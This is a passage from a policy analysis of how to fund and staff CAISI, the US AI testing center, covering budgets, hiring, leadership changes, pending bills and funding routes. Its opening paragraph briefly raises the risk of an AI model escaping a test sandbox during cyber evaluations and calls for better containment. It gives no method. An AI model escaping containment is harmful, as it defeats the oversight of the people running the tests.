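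More testing also brings risk. CAISI runs cyber evaluations on models with reduced safeguards, and doubling the number of these tests without improving containment would increase the chance that the next escape starts on a government network. Part of any budget increase should therefore pay for isolated computers, people to monitor the tests, and outside experts to try to break the sandbox first.

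## How to check that money becomes working capacity

After Congress passes a budget, the White House has to release the money, and NIST then has to use it to hire engineers, sign contracts, buy isolated computers and set up secure rooms for CAISI. Developers also have to provide the models. A delay at any of these steps leaves CAISI with less capacity than its budget suggests, and most delays leave signs that an outsider can look for.

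### Getting the money released

An agency can't spend an appropriation until the White House's Office of Management and Budget apportions it by deciding how much the agency may commit and when. NIST's FY2026 spend plan was due by about early March, but Gates and Szakal still listed it as under review on 16 June, with three and a half months of the fiscal year left.

NIST could still pay its staff during the review. The delay probably affected new commitments more, since a manager may not want to sign a year-long contract or recruit a new team while the allocation could still change. This matters more for CAISI than for most of NIST, because Congress gave the center "up to" $10 million and the plan should show how much of that it gets. The first questions for NIST are therefore when the plan cleared and how much it gave CAISI. NIST's research money doesn't expire, so a late release delays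 work but doesn't cancel it.

Money released late usually leaves a large unspent balance, such as the quarter of its AI money that NIST hadn't committed by the end of FY2025. But slow hiring and contracts that slip past 30 September also leave money unspent. The administration froze most federal civilian hiring for much of 2025, which may explain part of NIST's balance. The freeze can't explain all of it, because NIST's quantum and biotechnology programs faced the same freeze and committed nearly all their money.

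Money left over from one year is a fair reason to ask whether NIST needs more, but it is weak evidence either way. NIST expected to commit $70.0 million for AI in FY2026, including the leftover money, and the FY2028 justification should show whether it did. If another $14 million is left over, Congress should find out what is holding up the spending before it adds much more.

### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

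The federal limit on total pay is about half the median pay of a software engineer at an AI company. Kratsios acknowledged the problem at the July 2026 hearing where he backed more resources for CAISI. According to FedScoop, he wants skilled people to do "tours of duty", working in government for a limited period before they return to better-paid work.

The US Tech Force, a federal hiring program, works in a similar way. Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026) says companies such as Oracle, Meta and Palantir in effect lend employees to the government for limited terms and guarantee them a job when they return. The guarantee makes it less risky to leave a good job but creates a conflict of interest for an evaluator. An engineer who expects to go back to Meta shouldn't test Meta's models, and Meta's competitors may not want that person to see theirs.

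Short tours also lose a lot of working time. Suppose NIST takes three months to fill each vacancy and the new employee needs another three months to become fully productive. A two-year tour then provides 21 productive months out of every 27, or 78%, while a one-year tour provides nine out of 15, or 60%. At 60%, a center with 30 jobs would have the equivalent of 18 fully productive people. A test can also take more than a year to build, so an employee on a one-year tour might leave before anyone runs it.

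Hiring may take longer than three months. Federal agencies have taken roughly 100 days on average to fill a job in recent years, and a high-level security clearance can add many months. Agencies can sometimes use direct hiring, which shortens the wait by skipping parts of the normal competition. It doesn't raise the salary, so it helps to know which problem the center has. If candidates turn down offers, the problem is probably pay, but if they accept and then wait five months to start, it is the hiring process.

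### Staff losses since 2025

At a House hearing in January 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, asked Kratsios how the government could recruit technologists after firing so many the year before. Kratsios called the firings and the new hiring program "separate issues". But a candidate deciding whether to leave a secure job will probably consider both.

At that hearing, Representative Haley Stevens said NIST would lose about 500 jobs under a $325 million cut that the administration had proposed for FY2026. Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts to NIST, so her figure is not a count of people who left.

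NIST's budget tables offer a rough check on vacancies. They list 93 AI positions for FY2026, 12 more than in FY2025, but only 82 full-time equivalents, about 12% fewer than the number of positions. If each new position stayed vacant for a quarter of the year, as NIST assumes in its FY2027 request, that would explain three of the 11 missing full-time equivalents. The other eight could be due to departures, slow hiring or part-time staff. These are mid-year estimates for all of NIST's AI work, so they can't show how many people CAISI has lost.

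ABC News reports departures from CAISI without giving a number. In a group of about 30, even one departure could remove the only specialist in a subject. But in July, Transformer still described CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They included its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

### Computers, secure rooms and buildings

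A federal office needs a contract to rent computing, and the system needs security approval before it holds sensitive data. If either takes too long, evaluators may have to rely on free credits from the developer or run smaller tests. Published evaluations often state how many attempts a model got and how many tokens it could use. If CAISI used much lower limits than UK AISI on similar tasks, readers could reasonably suspect a shortage of computing.

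If CAISI lacks an approved room and computers for classified tests, its staff have to borrow another agency's or leave the work to the NSA. Outsiders probably can't learn what happens in the room, but they could reasonably ask how many employees have clearances and how often those employees can use an approved room.

NIST's buildings matter mainly if CAISI wants its own hardware, which needs electricity, cooling and locked space. The administration requested $87.8 million for NIST's facilities in FY2027, 31% less than the $128.0 million that Congress provided for maintenance and repairs in FY2026. Annual operating costs would take $53.8 million, leaving $34.0 million for projects. Gates and Szakal list $7.7 million for heating and air conditioning, $5.5 million each for elevators and emergency repairs, and $4.0 million for work such as fixing roofs, but they don't list a secure room for AI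 testing.

A leaking roof hardly affects an engineer who tests a model on the developer's servers. But if CAISI needed a secure computer room, the room might compete with urgent repairs for the same money.

### Models to test

CAISI has had early access to some models since about its first year. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, it agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It had about $10 million a year and no power to compel companies to take part, so access seems to depend more on the companies' trust than on the budget.

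If CAISI lost that access, it could test closed models only after their release, and its published assessments would probably cover mostly open-weight models. The assessments it published from May to July 2026 were of Chinese models, but this doesn't prove that American companies had stopped cooperating. Two sources told Transformer in July that CAISI's frontier testing was continuing, so it may have had American results that it couldn't publish.

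### CAISI's leadership and publications in 2026

CAISI's regular funding hardly changed in 2026, but its leadership, freedom to publish and place in government changed. Much of what is known about these changes comes from unnamed officials.

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the center, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes a spokesman praising Fall. The only official reason for dropping Burns was that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

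MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* says the Washington Post reported a more specific reason, which is that Burns lost the job after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The report is plausible because Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, but the government hasn't confirmed it. Accounts also differ on whether Burns had really started. Transformer says he was four days into the job, while Mitchell's sources say he was still onboarding.

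In May, the department removed from its website an announcement of the center's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cites unnamed people who said the White House had ordered the removal while it finished Executive Order 14409.

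The same report, from 9 June, is the main source for the instruction to stop publishing. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, reportedly told CAISI to halt its public model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. In its on-the-record statement, the White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda and working closely together.

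The government has good reasons to keep some findings secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network, for example, could help someone repeat the attack. That risk justifies removing the dangerous details, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a comparison of scores.

Budd, a Republican, objected to the halt in his letter of 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but argued that published findings help outside researchers and let businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied in Commerce Secretary Lutnick, which suggests he thought the White House was making the decision. His evidence was the Journal's report, so the letter doesn't independently confirm the halt.

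The halt was not complete, or it didn't last. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, is a full evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model. It found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Later in July, NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models.

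Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed this and said Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only three weeks earlier, would also run CAISI for the time being. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary, although its statement in April had called him "the next Director" without mentioning this. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the administration didn't say why he resigned.

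The department expected to name a successor within weeks. On 8 November, 111 days later, ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent head.

In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked Lutnick to explain the departures, the removed announcement and the blocked reports. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment fits this complaint. It covers capabilities, safeguards and security but not censorship. The AI Action Plan called for the center to study censorship in Chinese models, but to publish the results only "as appropriate".

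Khanna also cited reports that the White House had forced Fall to leave. The department says he resigned, and Axios doesn't mention any pressure on him.

Three of CAISI's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to CNA, a White House official explained the move to The Information in October, saying coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders should be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would mean the White House was already involved around the time Burns lost the job.

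In November, ABC News cited two former officials who said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They may have been describing the same plan or an early version of it. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Outsiders can't easily verify an informal arrangement, because the center can stay in NIST's budget and on its organization chart while someone else directs its work.

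### Closer to the White House

Working more closely with the White House could make CAISI more influential. The center had little say in the June decisions on Anthropic's most advanced models. In July, the White House included the Commerce Department in Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, but left CAISI out. If CAISI's leaders worked alongside the officials who make these decisions, the center's test results would be more likely to arrive in time to influence them. UK AISI seems to benefit from similar access to the Prime Minister.

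According to ABC News, some people think the move could also bring more money. The FY2028 budget request will be a good test of this argument, particularly if it includes more money for CAISI than the FY2027 request did.

The risk is that the same officials would supervise the tests, negotiate with the companies and decide what the public learns. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this work. Moving three senior people could also weaken the center, because they would be about a tenth of its staff and probably a larger share of its experienced managers.

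CAISI could lose independence as it gains influence. It could limit that risk by briefing the White House first but publishing on a fixed schedule and explaining any delay in writing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does something similar with its monthly jobs report, which the President's economic advisers see shortly before the public does. But a schedule can't protect the people who produce the numbers. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner in August 2025 after a weak report.

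### Which problems money can solve

A center that publishes few evaluations may lack money, staff, authority or permission to report. These problems look different from outside and need different remedies.

| What is missing | Likely signs | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Most jobs filled and most funds committed, but many important models untested | A larger budget |
| People | Long vacancies, unspent money, acting managers | Higher pay, faster hiring, a permanent director |
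| Authority | Late or refused access, findings that officials and companies ignore | Legal powers or a formal role in decisions |
| Freedom to report | Finished evaluations that nobody outside government can read | Clear rules on publication |

CAISI shows signs of all four. With an extra $16 million at the start of 2026, it could have hired more testers and bought more computing power. But Burns would almost certainly still have lost the job, the order to stop publishing would have applied to more reports, and no one would have had to act on the findings.

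But these problems don't show that $10 million is enough. The Wall Street Journal's sources said CAISI kept evaluating models internally after the June order, so the public lost more information than the government did. Someone who counted only published reports might conclude that the center had stopped working or was wasting its money.

Congress could reasonably wait for a permanent director before paying for 150 new employees. The lack of one is a weaker reason to delay a small funding increase for a specific test, because the center already has people who could start building the test.

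### Measures to ask for

Members of Congress can ask NIST these questions in writing or at a hearing. Anyone else can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, although the act covers only records that already exist, and the government can withhold classified ones. Either way, the answer should cover CAISI separately from NIST's other AI work.

- Vacancies: the number of approved jobs, the number filled, and how long each empty one has been open. It also helps to know how many people left during the year and which managers are only acting.
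- Unspent balances: how much money the center received, how much it committed, and why the rest is left.
- Days from model access to report: CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after Z.ai released the model and published it nine days later. For a closed model, the count should start when the developer provides access, which may be weeks before the public release. UK AISI's six days for Mythos aren't comparable, because it had the model before the announcement.
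- Share of frontier releases tested: this needs a fixed list of models, or the center could improve its score by leaving out the ones it missed. Without the requested increase, NIST plans four published reports in FY2027. If each covered one model, they would cover 15% to 33% of releases, using the earlier range of 12 to 26 a year. With the increase, eight reports would cover 31% to 67%. The figures for American and Chinese models should be separate, since access to them works differently.
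- Results published: the number of evaluations finished, the number made public, and the reason for withholding each of the others. Counting headlines isn't enough, because NIST lists model assessments alongside guidance on statistics, workshop findings and an agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI tools for federal agencies.

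## How to choose where more money comes from

Congress can appropriate more money for CAISI, the administration can move money it already has, or AI companies can pay. These options differ in how much they could raise, how soon the money would arrive, how long it would last, and who would gain influence over the center.

### What the bills in Congress would do

Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032. The text before the House Science Committee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would have the center evaluate American and foreign models, look for security flaws, offer developers voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified tests, and support NIST's work on standards. The center's legal basis would expire five years after enactment.

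Several of the bill's provisions would help at little cost. The Commerce Department would have to appoint a director within three months and report to Congress every year on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps. It could also hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them as much as the Vice President. But the bill would do little about the halt on publications, because it allows the director to publish evaluations without requiring it.

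The $20 million is less than the $27 million the administration requested for FY2027. House rules generally let a member object to an appropriation that exceeds the authorized amount, although the House often waives those rules. If the bill passed unchanged, opponents could use the lower authorization to argue against the $27 million.

Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" when he offered the $100 million amendment that he later withdrew, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 experts. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher amount but didn't want the change to endanger the bill.

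Obernolte wrote his broader draft with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would authorize $100 million a year for FY2027 to FY2029, and the center's legal basis would expire after three years. The draft would give CAISI 27 duties, some of which have little to do with frontier testing, such as listing occupations that need AI training.

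Under the draft, CAISI would also license private auditors, review their reports and receive developers' reports of serious incidents. The $100 million would therefore pay for part of a regulatory system. It isn't directly comparable to the $20 million in H.R. 9363, or to IFP's $84 million, which covers different duties.

The Senate's bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would write CAISI into law without specifying its funding. The center's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI, which is closer to the standards role that Kratsios favored in January.

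The Senate bill could raise CAISI's costs. If the Energy Department's national laboratories provided computing or experts under the bill's AI testing provisions, NIST would have to reimburse them unless the Commerce Secretary waived the requirement. Some laboratory experts now help CAISI while the Energy Department pays their salaries.

### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals has become law. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 on 25 June. Eleven bills contain most of the broader draft, and none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

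The draft's rules for developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Four senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February. A version of it cleared committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk, but never became law.

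In late November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. Any bill that hasn't become law by then expires, and its sponsors would have to start again under Democratic committee leaders.

Even if a bill passes, CAISI might get no extra money. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which H.R. 9363 would amend, authorized $93.7 million for NIST's AI work in FY2025. NIST's AI line received $51.0 million that year, about 54% of the authorized amount. The two categories may not match exactly, but that can't explain most of a gap this large. Congress could likewise authorize $100 million a year for CAISI and keep appropriating $10 million.

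An authorization is still worth having, because it would make the center harder to abolish and could fix problems with pay and leadership. But someone who mainly wants more testing should concentrate on the appropriators. The most valuable result would be a larger amount for CAISI in the explanatory statement, preceded by the words "no less than". Congress would still have to renew it every year, but agencies pay for most of their permanent work this way.

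### Moving money within NIST

NIST could give CAISI more of the STRS account, which pays for NIST's laboratories. IFP puts the account at about $1.1 billion and says NIST's leaders can move roughly 70% of it. The $1.1 billion probably includes earmarks, which NIST can't redirect. Without them the account had $843.9 million in FY2026, and 70% of that is about $590 million.

An extra $16 million for CAISI would take 2.7% of this flexible money. Raising CAISI from its $11 million base to IFP's $84 million would take over 12%. The account could therefore pay for a modest expansion, but a very large one would seriously damage other research.

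The loss would be more noticeable if the money came only from NIST's other AI work. IFP suggests that some of this work overlaps with CAISI's. But the budget for this other work was about $45 million in FY2026, so taking $16 million would cut it by more than a third. NIST might have to cut the sealed-data tests or the program that tests detectors of AI-generated media, both of which measure things CAISI doesn't. Moving money from quantum science or biotechnology would avoid this, but the administration already wants to cut both.

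NIST's leaders also have less freedom than the 70% suggests. The FY2026 explanatory statement gives CAISI "up to" $10 million, so NIST would probably need the appropriations committees' consent to give it much more. If they agreed, the money could arrive within months. But a later NIST director could move it back just as easily, and the laboratories that lost it would have good reason to ask for its return.

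### Other money in the executive branch

The Commerce Department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund is better suited to equipment than to staff. Congress lets the department put unspent money from expired appropriations into the fund, mainly to pay for computer systems and facility improvements. IFP says the fund typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year, but other Commerce agencies compete for the money.

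CAISI could use a one-time payment from this fund for isolated computers or a secure room, but it would need other money for electricity, maintenance and operating staff. The payment would leave more of its annual budget for staff, though it might delay a computer upgrade or building repair elsewhere in the department.

CAISI could also sell its services to other agencies under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency buy work from another at cost. For example, the Pentagon might pay CAISI to test a model it wants to use. Six thorough tests would bring in about $5 million, at the earlier estimate of $834,000 each.

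Those six tests would also take 480 person-weeks, or a year's work for more than nine people. CAISI has only about 30 employees, so it would have to hire or drop some of its own tests. The income would end when the contracts did, so it would be a weak basis for permanent hiring. The paying agency would also choose which models to test and might classify the results. A few contracts could improve CAISI's work by showing it what other agencies need, but if it depended on them, it could have little time for models that no agency planned to buy.

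Borrowing staff is probably the fastest way to get help. Universities and some nonprofits can lend people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, usually for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. Federal agencies can also lend employees. If the lenders paid for everything, ten borrowed staff would provide about $3.5 million worth of staff time a year at IFP's rate.

But agencies that lend staff lose those experts, and they can ask for them back in an emergency, which may be when CAISI needs them most. Federal spending rules also generally require the borrowing agency to pay for a long assignment unless the work serves the lending agency's own mission. IFP favors several of these options but acknowledges that borrowed staff and contracts from other agencies wouldn't be enough even for its limited version of CAISI.

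### A foundation that accepts donations

The EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could raise money from companies and philanthropists to support NIST's work. Members introduced it in the previous Congress and again in this one, but it has not passed. IFP supports the bill and says the foundation could pay for fellowships and partnerships, while CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work.

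A gift of $5 million could pay for 14 fellows for a year at IFP's rate, or for most of a question set and laboratory trial. Donors like projects with a clear end, and a foundation could fund them without waiting for the annual budget. A foundation would be a much less reliable way to pay 100 salaries every year, and it would need time to hire staff and raise money.

Donations could also compromise CAISI's independence. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health canceled a large trial of moderate drinking after an internal review found that employees had sought money from alcohol companies. The companies were paying through the agency's nonprofit foundation, but that didn't remove the conflict.

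A NIST foundation could reduce the risk by refusing donations from AI developers for anything connected with evaluations. It would also have to vet other donors, since some philanthropists who support AI safety have investments in AI companies. At a minimum, it should disclose every gift and give donors no say over which models CAISI tests or what CAISI publishes.

### What drug-review fees show

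Medicine has the most developed example of companies paying for their own review. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The FDA and the industry negotiate an agreement every five years, and Congress then writes the fees into law.

The law sets a base amount of revenue, which the FDA adjusts each year for inflation and workload. About 20% comes from application fees and 80% from annual charges on approved drugs. In FY2026, the fee for an application that needed clinical data was about $4.7 million, and the annual charge was about $440,000 per product. A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

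Fees, including separate ones for generic drugs, now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's human drugs program. They are supposed to add to public funding instead of replacing it, so the FDA can collect them only if Congress keeps its contribution above a set minimum.

The fees came with deadlines. The FDA aims to finish 90% of standard reviews within ten months and 90% of priority reviews within six, with an extra two months at the start for most new drugs. Before the fees, a typical review took around two years. The strongest argument for the system is that patients got new drugs much sooner.

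Critics argue that the FDA has become dependent on the companies it regulates. The industry helps negotiate the agency's goals, and the FDA would lose much of its staff if Congress failed to renew the fees that companies pay. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. If Carpenter and his colleagues were right, the deadlines were mainly at fault, and Congress could have collected the fees without setting deadlines. But the companies agreed to pay largely because they wanted faster reviews.

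### Whether developers could pay similar fees

The drug fees work partly because a company can't sell a new drug without the FDA's approval. An AI developer can release a model without involving CAISI, so if CAISI charged for each voluntary test, a developer could avoid the fee by refusing the test. The fee would be trivial for OpenAI, but it would give CAISI a financial reason to keep developers happy.

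A levy on every large developer would avoid this problem, because a company would owe the same amount whether or not it provided a model. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would allow something similar by letting CAISI charge fees to the auditors it licensed and to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CAISI would set the fees through public rulemaking and could spend them without waiting for an appropriation.

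The companies could easily afford this. If five of them shared the cost equally, each would pay $3 million a year for the selective testing program priced earlier, or $16.8 million for IFP's full version of CAISI. The money would keep coming during a stopgap budget, when CAISI otherwise can't expand.

The draft sets no minimum for public funding, so Congress could cut CAISI's appropriation as the fees came in. It limits the fees to CAISI's costs but doesn't cap those costs, so the companies would probably object to any expansion. Writing the rules and dealing with objections could easily take a year, and the arrangement expires after three.

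Having so few payers is a more basic problem. If CAISI got all its money from five companies and one successfully challenged the fee in court, the agency would lose at least a fifth of its budget. The companies could also lobby together when the fees came up for renewal. The FDA's fees come from hundreds of companies, so no single company has as much influence.

Fees would therefore work best as an addition to a public budget large enough to pay for the core staff. The law should set the fees by a formula that doesn't depend on test results, rather than leave CAISI to negotiate them with the companies. Some of the money would have to pay for tests of Chinese open-weight models, whose developers may have no American business to charge. American companies might complain about paying to test their competitors, but they benefit if buyers learn that a rival model is insecure.

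### Making developers pay private auditors

Another option is to keep CAISI's budget as it is and make developers hire private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 will require these audits from 2028, unless a federal law overrides it first. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding their own audit requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan's outline from November would let states keep stricter laws.

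*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter piece by the commentator amuse on X, describes two kinds of review that the FRONTIER Act would require. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety plans. A company with a weak plan could still pass. The very largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed organization to judge whether their plans are good enough.

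Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that competing auditors can improve their methods faster than Congress can update a law. The government could revoke the license of an auditor who did poor work. The approach would also bring more people into testing without requiring them to accept federal salaries.

But an auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, and competition could make this worse if developers choose the least demanding firm. American financial auditing had the same problem. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress left auditing to private firms but created a public board in 2002 to inspect them. Listed companies and brokers pay for the board through a compulsory levy.

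Capacity is a problem too. The newsletter warns that a shortage of approved auditors could delay small developers, although the bill would have the Government Accountability Office study the market every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His own bill would require the NSA to review powerful models before release but let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so it would also depend on public funding.

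Private audits would leave a lot of work for CAISI or another public body:

- repeating some of the auditors' tests to see whether the results hold up
- comparing models from different companies under the same conditions
- running tests that need classified information
- testing foreign models whose developers hire no American auditor
- investigating incidents that the auditors missed

Someone would also have to license the auditors. If CAISI assigned ten people to this, at IFP's rate, and repeated thorough tests on two models a year, it would need about $5.2 million, roughly half its current budget. Private audits could save public money later by reducing the number of tests CAISI runs itself, but Congress would have to spend more at first.

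### When developers ask for more public testing

AI companies have repeatedly asked Congress to pay for public testing, from Anthropic's $15 million proposal in 2023 to Altman's meetings with congressional leaders in June 2026. Their view is useful because they know how hard their models are to test and have worked with CAISI's staff. But public testing would also give them free expert advice and a government test they could mention to customers, and it might help them avoid stricter rules.

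The FRONTIER Act could replace several state laws with one national system, which gives AI companies another reason to support federal oversight. The newsletter cites a September Washington Examiner report that said OpenAI's lobbyists were backing some of the act's provisions. OpenAI's support may be sincere, but Congress shouldn't treat it as independent evidence of how much testing the country needs.

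A developer that calls for more public funding would be more convincing if it also accepted a compulsory levy and gave CAISI the right to publish unfavorable results. Accepting only the levy would prove little, because $16.8 million a year is a small amount for a company that earns tens of billions, and unfavorable published results could cost it far more.

### Comparing the routes

A regular appropriation should pay for CAISI's permanent staff, because a test program needs the same people for several years and their jobs shouldn't depend on a developer, a donor or another agency. Other sources can pay for specific things. For example, the Nonrecurring Expenses Fund can pay for computers, and a foundation can pay for a laboratory trial. A levy on developers becomes more attractive if Congress makes testing mandatory. The sizes and speeds below are rough judgments.

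| Route | Likely size | Speed | How long it lasts | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger appropriation | $5 million to $75 million more a year | Spring 2027 at the earliest | Congress renews it yearly | Independent of companies, exposed to politics |
| Moving money within STRS | Up to about $16 million a year | Months, with the committees' consent | Until NIST's priorities change | Little change, but other laboratories lose money |
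| Nonrecurring Expenses Fund | A few million dollars, once | Months | One purchase | Little change |
| Work for other agencies | Around $5 million a year | Months | Until each contract ends | Paying agencies choose the tests |
| Borrowed staff | Around ten people | Weeks to months | Usually two to four years | Depends on the lender |
| NIST Foundation | A few million dollars a year | A year or more after the EPIC Act passes | As long as donors give | Risky if developers or their investors donate |
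| Levy on developers | $15 million to $84 million a year | A year or more after a law passes | Three years in the current draft | Good with a fixed formula, poor with negotiated fees |
| Mandatory private audits | No money for CAISI; developers pay the auditors | From 2028 in Illinois | As long as the law does | Auditors depend on developers unless a public body checks them |
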